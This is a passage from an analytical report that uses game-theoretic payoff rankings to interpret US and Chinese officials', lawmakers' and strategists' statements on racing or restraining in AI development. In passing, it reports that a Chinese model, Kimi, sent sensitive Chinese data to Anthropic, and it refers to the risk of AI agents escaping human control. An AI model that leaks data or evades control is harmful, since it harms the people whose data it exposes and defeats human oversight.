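Trump's position resembles the one Bessent attributes to Beijing. Bessent believes China talks only because it is behind, and Trump, whose country leads, said that a leader should not open up. A Chinese official could use Trump's remark as evidence that Washington would exploit any restraint, just as Bessent uses his own guess about China.

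In November, Trump sounded more flexible. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, 2026). This is the closest he has come to conditional restraint. His condition leaves room for rules that bind both countries equally, since those would not leave the United States behind. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that while AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026). That statement included no condition about China.

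The two remarks are easier to reconcile if Trump accepts only guardrails that barely slow AI development. In early October he announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large technology companies, while rejecting calls to work with China on safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The 30-day reviews are also voluntary. Even if every company took part, a review would last about a seventh of the average seven-month American lead that Epoch AI measured, and a lab could work on its next model in the meantime. An official with any of the four rankings could accept safeguards this light, so they are not evidence that Trump would accept a real slowdown.

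### Misuse as a separate game

Officials treat misuse by non-state actors differently from the race for capability. In his May interview, Bessent proposed working with China on misuse but insisted on staying ahead of China. Brown reported that the September talks with He covered agents that escape human control, and terrorists or other non-state groups that might use AI for hacking or biological threats. That month Trump and Xi agreed on an alert system, and Trump then rejected a broader safety deal. If misuse and the race for capability are separate games, these two decisions need not conflict.

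| | Race for capability | Misuse by non-state actors |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint means | Developing AI more slowly | Testing and safeguarding models before release |
| A government that refuses alone may gain | A lead over its rival | Wider sales of its models |
| Its refusal mainly endangers | The rival, unless it loses control of its own AI | Both countries |

Neither government wants terrorists to have a powerful cyberweapon, whichever country built it. If only one of them safeguards its models, an attacker can use the other's. Each therefore has a reason to do what the other does, as in an assurance game. But if models without safeguards win enough customers abroad to make the risk seem worthwhile, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

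In October, Bessent worried that Chinese models could be 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones, "without guardrails", and available anywhere in the world. He did not think Beijing had been reckless on purpose. He said the Chinese "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are" until events such as one in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. In his account, China's ranking of outcomes was changing as it learned about the danger. A negotiator has an interest in saying this, since it lets the other side change its policy without embarrassment. Still, it is a kinder account than his claim in June that China talks only because it is behind.

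The two games overlap on the risk that AI agents escape control. That risk comes from building powerful systems quickly, so a government can't blame it on terrorists or on its rival. Thorough testing before release would reduce the risk but would also slow the developer down. Bessent put testing and human control on the agenda, which brought a small part of the race for capability into talks that seem to be about other things.

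### Three readings and a fourth

A deadlock would explain the arguments against slowing down that never mention China, including Vance's speech and most of what Trump said in September. It would also explain why officials such as Kratsios and Sriram Krishnan have measured success in exports or market share, since a joint slowdown would reduce American firms' sales. Bessent's statements fit this reading less well, because he says some risks are shared and has told the labs to slow down if they can't control their models. But the agreements he describes are about misuse and accidents, and a government could want all of them even in a deadlock over the pace of development.

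His insistence on leading and his belief that China would stop talking if it got ahead are consistent with a prisoner's dilemma. So is the administration's preference for voluntary rules at home and alerts abroad, which would leave the US little worse off if China cheated. But a government in a prisoner's dilemma prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, so it should be interested in limits that both sides can enforce. Neither Bessent nor Trump has proposed such limits. They may think that enforcement is impossible, or they may not want limits.

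The best evidence for an assurance game with low trust is Bessent's comments about shared risks and Trump's condition that guardrails must not leave America behind. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) describes each country as seeing the other as the problem, which is consistent with mutual distrust. But in September Trump cited America's lead, not distrust, as his reason for rejecting cooperation. The administration has also shown little interest in finding out whether China could be trusted, which an official who ranked the outcomes this way would most want to know.

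The evidence for chicken is the weakest. An official who saw that game would think a mutual race worse than coming second, and Bessent's "nothing else would matter" is close to the opposite. A player in chicken would refuse to put on the brakes and would promise, as Trump did, to do "whatever it takes" to lead, but people also say these things when racing is simply their best choice. Representative Brian Babin quoted Trump's promise in the Washington Examiner's *Trump sees the China threat* (2026). The planned incident channel is better evidence for chicken, because it resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis to avoid a war that neither wanted. It suggests that officials fear a disaster, but not that they would give way to avoid one.

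Differences within the administration make it hard to describe with a single label. Bessent and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, lead on China, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick led the AI discussions at the G20 meeting in September. Asked in May about reported sales of advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, Bessent said he had no knowledge of them and that such decisions belonged to the Commerce Department. Bessent, who talks to Beijing about shared risks, therefore does not control chip sales, one of the main tools for slowing or speeding China's progress.

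### A verdict on each comparison

| Comparison | Trump | Bessent | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| If China restrains: race or restrain? (T against R) | Race | Probably race | Moderate |
| If China races: race or restrain? (P against S) | Race | Race | High |
| Both restrain or both race? (R against P) | Both race | Unclear | Moderate for Trump, low for Bessent |
| What would China do? | Seldom says | Race if it were ahead, though it now sees more danger | Low |

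The second comparison has the strongest support because officials who disagree about markets, safety and chip sales agree on it. Trump's answer to the first is also fairly clear, since he treated a lead as a reason to press on. Bessent's is less clear. His argument about leverage implies he would use a lead to get an agreement, but he has not said which limits America would accept in return.

The evidence is thinnest on the third comparison, which determines whether there is anything to negotiate about the pace of AI. Trump's remarks best fit the deadlock ranking, though his November condition on guardrails leaves some doubt. Bessent's public statements fit the prisoner's dilemma and assurance rankings about equally well. To tell which he holds, an interviewer would need to ask him whether America would slow down if inspectors confirmed that China had.

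## What Congress and US policy experts say

Members of Congress write the laws on chip exports and AI safety, though they don't negotiate with Beijing. They disagree in public more than Trump's officials do, and some have said whether they think a mutual slowdown would be better than a mutual race, a question Bessent leaves open.

### The June 2025 hearing

The fullest exchange is in *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the transcript of a hearing by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) about competition with the CCP. The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank; Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official at the AI Policy Network; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

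Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix*, in which machines have escaped human control, and said that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI. He announced a bill to make AGI comply with human values and laws, and argued that nobody should release American or Chinese AI before knowing it is safe. He did not say whether America should follow that rule if China ignored it, so his remarks do not show how he ranked P against S.

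Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their AI systems, and whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. A member of Congress who believes this has a reason to prefer mutual restraint to the United States racing alone. But the same belief makes it less attractive for the United States to hold back alone, because it would still be exposed to a Chinese accident.

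Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked which red line the Chinese must not cross. Beall replied that the danger starts when an AI system can build its own successors, a limit that could apply to both countries. Moran agreed, but he had just asked how America could use automated AI research while keeping China from doing the same. If only China had to respect the limit, America would get T (the payoff when it defects and China cooperates) rather than R (the payoff when both cooperate).

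Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, called for an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI, but he also thought America had to win the race because it is hard to regulate from behind. He worried much less about whether America would follow the rules than about whether China would. For extreme uses, Moulton seems to want mutual restraint but expect China to cheat, much as Plous's senators expected of their rival during the Cold War. Mahnken thought such an agreement was a long way off because AI's development is so uncertain.

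Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted America to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. He expected the first country with superintelligence to set the rules for the rest of the world. Anyone who expects a prize that large would probably race even if China held back.

Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked how much caution would slow America down. Clark said that AI companies had seen no trade-off between safety and speed so far, and compared safety features to the seat belts and airbags that helped to sell cars. Mahnken disagreed, fearing that America would "tie ourselves in knots" over risks and suspecting that nobody in China was having the same conversation. Clark sounded less certain later in the hearing, when he told Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, that weighing safety against moving as quickly as possible was a challenge, and that it was too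 early to decide whether safety tests should be compulsory.

### Beall's two races

Beall told the committee that America was in two races with China. One was a familiar contest for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage, with AI as a new tool. The other was a race to superintelligence, which Beall described as humanity against time, because people might lose control of such a system no matter who built it.

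The commercial race and the superintelligence race may be different games. Beall wanted to win the commercial race through deregulation and acceleration, a position close to deadlock. He wrote that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", and recommended narrow talks with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. He also saw room to discuss guardrails if the two countries could verify each other's conduct, which is close to an assurance game.

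However, both races use the same chips, data centres and researchers, so a government that cannot slow one without slowing the other has to make one choice for both. Such a government might have the deadlock ranking in the commercial race and the assurance ranking in the superintelligence race. If the ranks from 4 to 1 measure how much each outcome is worth, its total payoff for an outcome is the commercial rank plus the superintelligence rank multiplied by a weight for how much that race matters.

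| Weight on superintelligence | T | R | P | S | Combined game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.75 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.25 | Deadlock |
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 13 | 14 | 9 | 4 | Assurance game |

The game changes at weights of 0.5 and 2, so two members of Congress could accept everything Beall said about both races and still disagree about whether to negotiate if one of them thinks superintelligence is remote. A limit that applied only to superintelligence would separate the races again. Beall's red line could be such a limit, although Moran's question suggests that some members want AI that can do AI research, as long as it is American.

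### From chip bills to a proposed pause

By January 2026, the AI race had become a stock phrase in Congress. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, declared an AI arms race while his committee considered environmental waivers for mineral refineries. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, cited the race to argue for coal power. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited it to attack the administration for letting some AI chips go to China. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, worried that "we just keep saying it" and asked what strategies members had.

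The two parties agree most about chips. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in June, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said the country could not let China gain a technological edge, and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, objected to sending China millions more American chips (IANS, *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing*, 2026). *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) also describes bipartisan support for keeping the US lead. This agreement is weak evidence about the payoffs members perceive, since a member who wants a treaty and one who wants dominance can both vote for the same chip bill.

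Two weeks later Representative Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks, both Republicans, spoke of an "indefinite race" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *JUST IN*, 2026). Banks compared chip sales to arming an enemy in a war, and Mast called America the superhero and China the supervillain. By Oye's argument about repeated games, a race without an end should leave room for cooperation, but someone who sees China as a supervillain is unlikely to expect it to reciprocate.

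Larger differences appeared in September, after a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and the heads of both called for a slower pace. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China", according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session anyway. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-sponsoring a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down.

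On 23 September, the day before Trump met Xi in Washington, 17 Democratic senators asked the president to seek a formal agreement with China and to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reported that they compared the task to nuclear arms talks with the Soviet Union. In their letter, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they also asked for technological verification of any agreement.

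Senators who propose a mutual pause presumably prefer it to a mutual race, so they don't see the competition as a deadlock. Their interest in verification is consistent with both a prisoner's dilemma, where each side wants to cheat, and an assurance game, where each side fears that the other wants to. The senators also wanted stronger safeguards at home without waiting for Beijing, so they would accept at least some restraint alone.

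Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would work with the State Department to seek international bans, but the American pause would not depend on them. Casar acknowledged that some people oppose a compulsory pause without an international deal. He replied that no other industry sets its own rules according to its own tolerance for risk, but this does not address what China would do during an American pause.

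| Speaker | If China restrains | If China races | Both restrain or both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torres | Probably race | Race | Not stated |
| Speaker Johnson | Not stated | Race | Not stated |
| Moulton | Not stated | Race | Both restrain, for extreme uses |
| The 17 senators | Not stated | Restrain a little | Both restrain |
| Sanders and Casar | Restrain | Restrain, at least for a time | Both restrain |

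Sanders and Casar come closest to the payoff ranking that Oye calls harmony. Sanders still wants a treaty, presumably because he doubts that China shares that ranking.

### Scoring every member's statements

Hearings favour members of Congress who like to talk about AI. An independent researcher spent a few hundred dollars trying to cover every member. The researcher used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for each member's public statements on AI, then GPT-4o to score how seriously the member took AGI, how much they feared a risk to humanity, and how far competition with China drove their views. The researcher plotted the scores against a measure of ideology.

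The search found no substantial statements from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Roughly 20 members, from both parties, took AGI seriously. The researcher described about a third of these as worried mainly about losing to China, and all but one of that third were Republicans. Most of the members most worried about a risk to humanity were Democrats, but the scores showed little other pattern.

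On the China scale, 0 meant that the member did not mention China or did not think it relevant, 50 meant that China was one reason among several, and 100 meant that it was the only reason and that the member took the race seriously. Most members had China in mind when they discussed AI, and the most conservative were more likely than the most progressive to treat it as the only reason.

The scale measures how much China matters in a member's argument, so members with opposite payoffs can get the same score. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, said that if America fell behind China, all other risks would seem tame. That ranks S last but leaves the other three outcomes unranked. Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican whom the researcher described as mostly focused on winning, said that humankind might have been better off not developing AI, but that "the cat's out of the bag". He appears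 to prefer that nobody race, but to favor racing because others will. A member in deadlock would prefer that everyone race. A score of 0 is also ambiguous, because it covers both members who never thought about China and members who considered it and dismissed it.

Some scores also rest on little evidence. The researcher counted Tokuda among the worried because of her question at the June 2025 hearing, but a member can ask whether something is possible without believing it is. The researcher checked many of the quotations and found few errors, but only spot-checked the scores and called them noisy. A better method for studying payoffs would be to have the model answer the three comparisons for each member, supply a quotation for every answer, and reply "not stated" where it found none. Most members would probably be marked "not stated" on whether to race against a restrained China.

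### Who spread the race story

Technology companies had reasons to encourage this talk. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that they invoked China to support whatever they wanted from the government. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill on safety testing would let China take the lead. The day after attending Trump's 2025 inauguration, the head of Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement saying that America must win "the AI War". In its advice on the administration's Action Plan, OpenAI tied every proposal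 to China, including one for looser copyright rules on training data.

Anthropic and Nvidia used the same story, but Anthropic used it to ask for tighter chip controls and Nvidia to ask for looser ones. Transformer discloses that its main funder also funded research groups that helped shape the Biden administration's thinking on chips.

If a company convinces a member of Congress that China is racing and that coming second would be a catastrophe, it changes the ranking of outcomes the member attributes to China and lowers S. In an assurance game, both changes favour racing, even if the member still likes mutual restraint best. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. If so, a member's talk of a race may have more to do with the bill under discussion, such as Guthrie's refinery waivers, than with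 AI.

But the fear of losing leadership in AI predates the lobbying that Transformer describes. Senator Ted Cruz warned against ceding that leadership to China and Russia in the autumn of 2016, before China published its national AI plan. Republican leaders also kept making the argument when some of the companies dropped it. Speaker Johnson gave his warning about China the day after the companies' heads called for a slower pace.

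The other reply is that the story is largely true. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that "the competition itself is real", but he thought the race an incomplete description and said people use it to win support for policies that should be judged on their merits. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, gave the House select committee some of the evidence in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*. Mahmood cited Anthropic's report of more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Chinese companies used the answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets to benefit China.

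This is good evidence that Chinese developers are trying hard to catch up, and a reason not to rely on promises. It does not show what China would do if America held back, because a government that feared being left behind would also copy the leader.

Mahmood thinks copying may explain why Chinese models stay a steady few months behind American ones. He does not say so, but if he is right, a pause at the American frontier would leave Chinese labs with less to copy, and America would lose less by holding back alone than most members of Congress fear. How much less depends on how well those labs would do without copying.

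The committee and the companies have since come to disagree about what winning requires. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, interviewed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and then called him "very naive" about China in a press release on 1 December 2026 (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026). Moolenaar found it hard to believe that Huang was unaware of the threat of Chinese espionage.

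### Surveys of local officials and policy experts

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,028 survey responses from elected county, city and township officials, about half collected in 2022 and half in 2023. Of these officials, 56% expected AI to make war between great powers more likely by 2050, and 24% did not know. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

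Respondents who fear war place a lower value on a mutual race (P), but they could still prefer either racing or giving way if China raced. Local officials also have no role in foreign policy, and those who vote for domestic rules may not support a joint pause.

No comparable survey covers former national policymakers' views on AI, but *The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston, 2026) reports their views on China. In December 2022, Lin and Ralston surveyed 1,931 members of the public and 1,270 foreign policy experts. The experts included 255 former senior officials from the George W. Bush, Obama and first Trump administrations, 231 think tank researchers and almost 800 academics. Respondents rated, on a scale from 0 to 6, the threat to American interests from the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building ports, railways and pipelines abroad.

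The former policymakers' average was 0.82 to 1.07 points higher than the other groups' averages, which were close to neutral. Republicans saw more threat than Democrats in every group, by 0.28 points among the public and 1.05 among the policymakers. Security specialists saw more threat than other experts, and East Asia specialists saw less. Lin and Ralston conclude that Washington's consensus on China is overstated.

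Lin and Ralston also tested what might reassure Americans. Everyone read that Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, had called concerns about the programme in Africa overstated. Some people read nothing more, while others read one of three randomly assigned reasons.

| Wang's reason | Change in perceived threat |
|---|---|
| China is waiving and restructuring African debts (costly signal) | Down 0.50 among think tank researchers |
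| Africa and the United States can both benefit (mutual gains) | Down about 0.5 among Republican experts, security experts and East Asia experts |
| America invests in Africa too, so China may (fairness) | Up about 0.23 among policymakers and the public |

None of the reasons reassured the policymakers. That may be because they hold firmer views, as Jervis would expect, but the test was weak. If Lin and Ralston split the policymakers evenly, only about 64 of them read each version. If ratings typically varied by 1.5 points around the average, the margin of error on a comparison would be about half a point. The effect on think tank researchers was close to that margin, so the survey could easily have missed an equally large effect on policymakers. The costly signal was also only a minister's description of debt relief, which costs less than granting the relief.

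The results apply only partly to AI. A threat rating bears on the attributed ranking, but respondents could see a large threat and still prefer mutual restraint. Outsiders can also check debt relief by looking at the contracts, while a decision not to train a model is harder to check. The respondents answered within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and the policymakers included nobody chosen for service under Biden or in Trump's second term. The differences between groups are more likely to carry over to AI than the sizes of those differences, because Lin and Ralston attribute the differences partly to professional training, which does not change with the subject.

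Lin and Ralston cite a finding by another scholar, Jeffrey Friedman, that could matter more for AI than their own. When national security officials judged statements to be 90% likely, the statements were true only 58% of the time. If an official with an assurance ranking is 90% sure that China will race, and is overconfident to the same degree, the chance that China will hold back is 42%, not 10%. With the payoffs in Katzke and Futerman's table, where the trust threshold is 11%, the official would race at the lower figure but restrain at the higher one. With a threshold of seven eighths, the official would race in either case. Friedman's figure comes from questions with known answers, and China's intentions may be harder to judge.

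The evidence that appeals to fairness backfire is more convincing for the public than for the small group of policymakers. Lin and Ralston suggest that Americans who do not see China as an equal hear a demand for equal treatment as a challenge to American primacy. A Chinese official who defended an AI programme by saying that America has one too would be making the same kind of appeal, and might make American listeners more suspicious.

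## What Chinese officials and strategists say

Chinese officials rarely contradict one another in public, so it is more useful to compare texts written for different readers. Beijing writes some documents to direct China's ministries, provinces and companies, and others to persuade foreign governments. If Beijing talks about restraint only to foreigners, an American official has some reason to discount it.

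### Instructions for China's own officials

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the plan that later AI policy has built on. In DigiChina's translation, *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the State Council calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and sets out to build a "first-mover advantage". It also admits that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, when its core AI industry was to exceed 1 trillion yuan. In *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xinhua, the state news agency, puts the core industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, although it may not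 count the same businesses.

The State Council justified the plan by arguing that developed countries were trying to seize the initiative, so China had to do so too. Its answer to the second of the four questions is therefore that China should race if others do. Its wish for a first-mover advantage suggests that China would also race if rivals held back, but the State Council did not consider that case. The dangers it listed were mostly lost jobs, invaded privacy and social instability, and it did not mention an AI escaping human control. It also never compared a joint slowdown with an open race.

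Xi Jinping has said little about AI directly. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, treats the official account of his April 2025 remarks to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, as one of very few such statements. The account's headline, as translated by Georgetown University's CSET in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), stresses self-reliance, applications and orderly development. Li, in *Building an Artificial Intelligence Governance System with Chinese Characteristics*, quotes Xi urging the country to "face up to gaps, redouble efforts". But Xi also told the Politburo that AI was an international public good and that he wanted global rules as early as possible, according to a translation quoted in Rinehart's *China's AI Strategy* (2025). The cooperation he described concerned common standards and help for poorer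 countries, not the pace of development.

Four months later the State Council issued its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through industry, science, consumption and government. Its target is to integrate AI into 90% of the economy by 2030, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). With that target, the government would lose a great deal from any limit on everyday AI.

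The national plan for 2026 to 2030, which the legislature adopted in March 2026, makes AI+ a top priority. It calls for "extraordinary measures" to make China self-reliant in technology, according to Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*. It also covers safety in much more detail than earlier plans did. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (aisafetychina, 2026) lists algorithm registration, security assessments, early warning of risks and emergency response. The only concrete risks the plan names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. At the same session, Qi Xiangdong, who chairs the security company Qi-Anxin, warned that AI could escape human control, but he spoke as a member of an advisory body.

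### What Beijing tells other governments

The fullest statement for foreign readers is the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It proposes testing AI systems by risk, keeping AI under human control, and working together to stop terrorists and criminal networks from misusing it. It asks major countries to be prudent about military AI. It also says that all countries "should have equal rights to develop and use AI", and opposes exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase that covers American chip controls without naming them.

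Xi repeated most of this at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He said AI should be "always under human control" and countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept". He hoped the "fine steed of AI" would gallop "with both speed and stability", and none of his four proposals would slow AI development.

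The day before, 29 countries had signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. The founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The agreement commits members to promoting cooperation and making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xi separately promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years and offered 30 countries an AI weather-warning system. These offers benefit the countries that receive them, but they also bring new users to Chinese AI, so a government racing for customers would have made them too.

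Chinese diplomats are clearer about how they see Washington. In June, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry" (Global Times, *AI should not be owned by major countries*, 2026). In August, another spokesperson, Lin Jian, was asked about a US plan to tell members of its AI partnership that they could not also join duplicate initiatives. He urged all parties to abandon the "zero-sum mentality" (Xinhua, *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI*, 2026).

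In a strictly zero-sum game, one side's gain is always the other's loss. If the two sides are evenly placed, a joint slowdown and an open race are worth the same to each, so R equals P. That is the border between the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock, where there is nothing to negotiate. Diplomats use "zero-sum" loosely, but taken literally, the term attributes to Washington a ranking of outcomes that would make an agreement on pace pointless.

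| Text | Race against a restrained rival? | Race against a racing rival? | Prefer mutual restraint? | What about the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan | Probably | Yes | Not stated | It is racing |
| 2023 initiative | Not stated | Not stated | Yes on misuse, silent on pace | Some countries obstruct others |
| April 2025 remarks | Probably | Yes | Yes on rules, silent on pace | Not stated |
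| Xi's 2026 speech | Not stated | Not stated | Yes on safety, silent on pace | Some put their own security first |

The answers in the third column depend on what kind of limit a negotiator has in mind. If both countries stopped work today, China would stay about seven months behind, the average gap that Epoch AI measured. An official who insists on equal rights to develop AI would object to that. If both instead agreed never to build systems beyond a certain capability, American labs would reach that ceiling first and Chinese labs would then catch up. The pause that 17 Democratic senators proposed resembles a halt, and the limit on self-improving AI that Beall suggested to Congress resembles a ceiling. Beijing could therefore prefer a mutual race to the senators' pause, but prefer Beall's limit to a mutual race. An American who wanted to keep the lead could have the opposite preferences.

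### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Analysts who read the same plans disagree about whether China's leaders are pursuing AGI. This matters because a government that expects AGI to determine who dominates the world will put a much higher value on racing while its rivals do not.

Chan, the Brookings researcher who told Congress that AGI is not the policymakers' goal, describes other races to make models cheaper to run, get people to use them, and build AI into robots, cars and other machines. Spending supports this account. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chan argues that if the competition depended only on computing power and a race to AGI, America would have the decisive advantage.

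Rinehart reaches a similar conclusion. He begins with Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University, who asked a panel in Washington why AI has not destabilised US-China relations more. If Xi believed what American labs say about AI transforming the economy, Krejsa would expect him to find even a slight American lead almost intolerable. Rinehart answers that Beijing is focused on near-term adoption. He cites an account of China's 2024 legislative session in which most delegates thought AGI was distant, a year after some had cheered for an AGI "moonshot". Beijing may instead find the lead intolerable and be responding quietly by building its own chips.

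Johnson (2025) takes the opposite view in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation. Johnson thinks frontier research and adoption are two parts of one strategy, in which adoption brings growth and legitimacy now, while research could give the Party control over general intelligence later. Johnson first cites a phrase in the 2017 plan about "general artificial intelligence" models and Xi's 2018 call for scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of AI. Local governments then went further. Beijing's city government supported a new institute for general AI in 2020 and published measures in 2023 for "exploring new paths toward AGI". Inner Mongolia and Anhui held competitions, and in April 2025 Shanghai started a programme with five branches of AGI research.

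Johnson's evidence is strongest for these local programmes and weaker for the national plans. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI in the American sense or AI with general uses. In a LessWrong thread, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, one commenter argues that "general-purpose" is the better translation in the 2017 plan. The phrases Johnson quotes from the August 2025 plan do not include the term. They concern AI agents, scientific models and companies built around AI, which Johnson calls "AGI-adjacent". Johnson also quotes the head of Alibaba, who called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Johnson takes this as a sign of what the Party-state believes, but a company raising money has its own reasons to talk this way, as OpenAI did in Washington.

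The March 2026 plan, which appeared after Johnson's article, strengthens the case somewhat. It calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development", the first such reference in a major national policy document, apart from a brief mention at a 2023 Politburo session. The wording closely resembles that of Beijing's city government three years earlier, which fits Johnson's view that local governments try out ideas that national planners later adopt. The LessWrong commenter adds that officials' promotions usually depend on the priorities in such plans. However, Trivium China takes the word "exploring" as a sign that the central government doubts the American method of simply building larger models, or does not want to commit to a disputed concept.

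Chinese scholars do not necessarily recognise an AGI goal either. Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. Lu's chapter appears in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection published by Tsinghua University. The collection came out in June, three months after the national plan, so Lu either wrote the chapter before the plan or does not read the plan's phrase as AGI. Lu writes that the United States concentrates resources on a few companies' best models, while China builds computing networks, data and applications from which general capabilities might grow.

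Each reading implies a different game, as the RAND model can illustrate. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that being first is worth 100, racing lowers a country's payoff by 10, and racing alone adds 25 percentage points to its chance of being first. If Beijing wants AGI for its own sake, second place might be worth 20. If Beijing cares mainly about adoption, second place might be worth 80, since a country can gain most of the benefits by using what others invent. In the last row, restraint also covers everyday uses, so a country that restrains loses 15.

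| Beijing's aim | What restraint covers | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI first | The most powerful models | 70 | 60 | 50 | 30 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Wide adoption | The most powerful models | 85 | 90 | 80 | 75 | Assurance game |
| Wide adoption | Everyday uses as well | 85 | 75 | 80 | 60 | Deadlock |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds as long as adoption narrows the gap between first and second place. If Chan is right, Beijing could accept a narrow limit on the most powerful models but refuse a broad one. American officials who think China is sprinting to AGI would then be wrong about its goals, and by racing they could prolong a contest that a narrow limit might end. If Johnson is right, the game is a prisoner's dilemma unless Beijing also fears the technology.

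Chan attributes China's emphasis on efficiency and adoption partly to policy and partly to a shortage of chips and capital, which is a reason for caution about his reading. If the shortage matters more, Beijing may change course once chips become plentiful, and Chinese companies already supplied 41% of the country's AI chips in 2025. China's drive for its own chip industry, which Chan compares to the Manhattan Project, does not show which explanation matters more, because Beijing would want the chips either way. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, also notes that Beijing treats AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it sees AI simply as a better tool for factories.

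On balance, the national documents support the adoption reading better, though the 2026 plan shows that Beijing wants to keep the other option open. They contain less about danger, and beliefs about danger are what would distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game. Officials often call for "controllable" AI, but the word has more than one use. In his April 2025 remarks, Xi wanted "autonomous and controllable" hardware and software, meaning technology that foreigners cannot cut off. Johnson expects the official phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable" to reflect the Party's concern with internal security. Neither use implies a fear that AI will escape everyone's control.

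### Military authors on America

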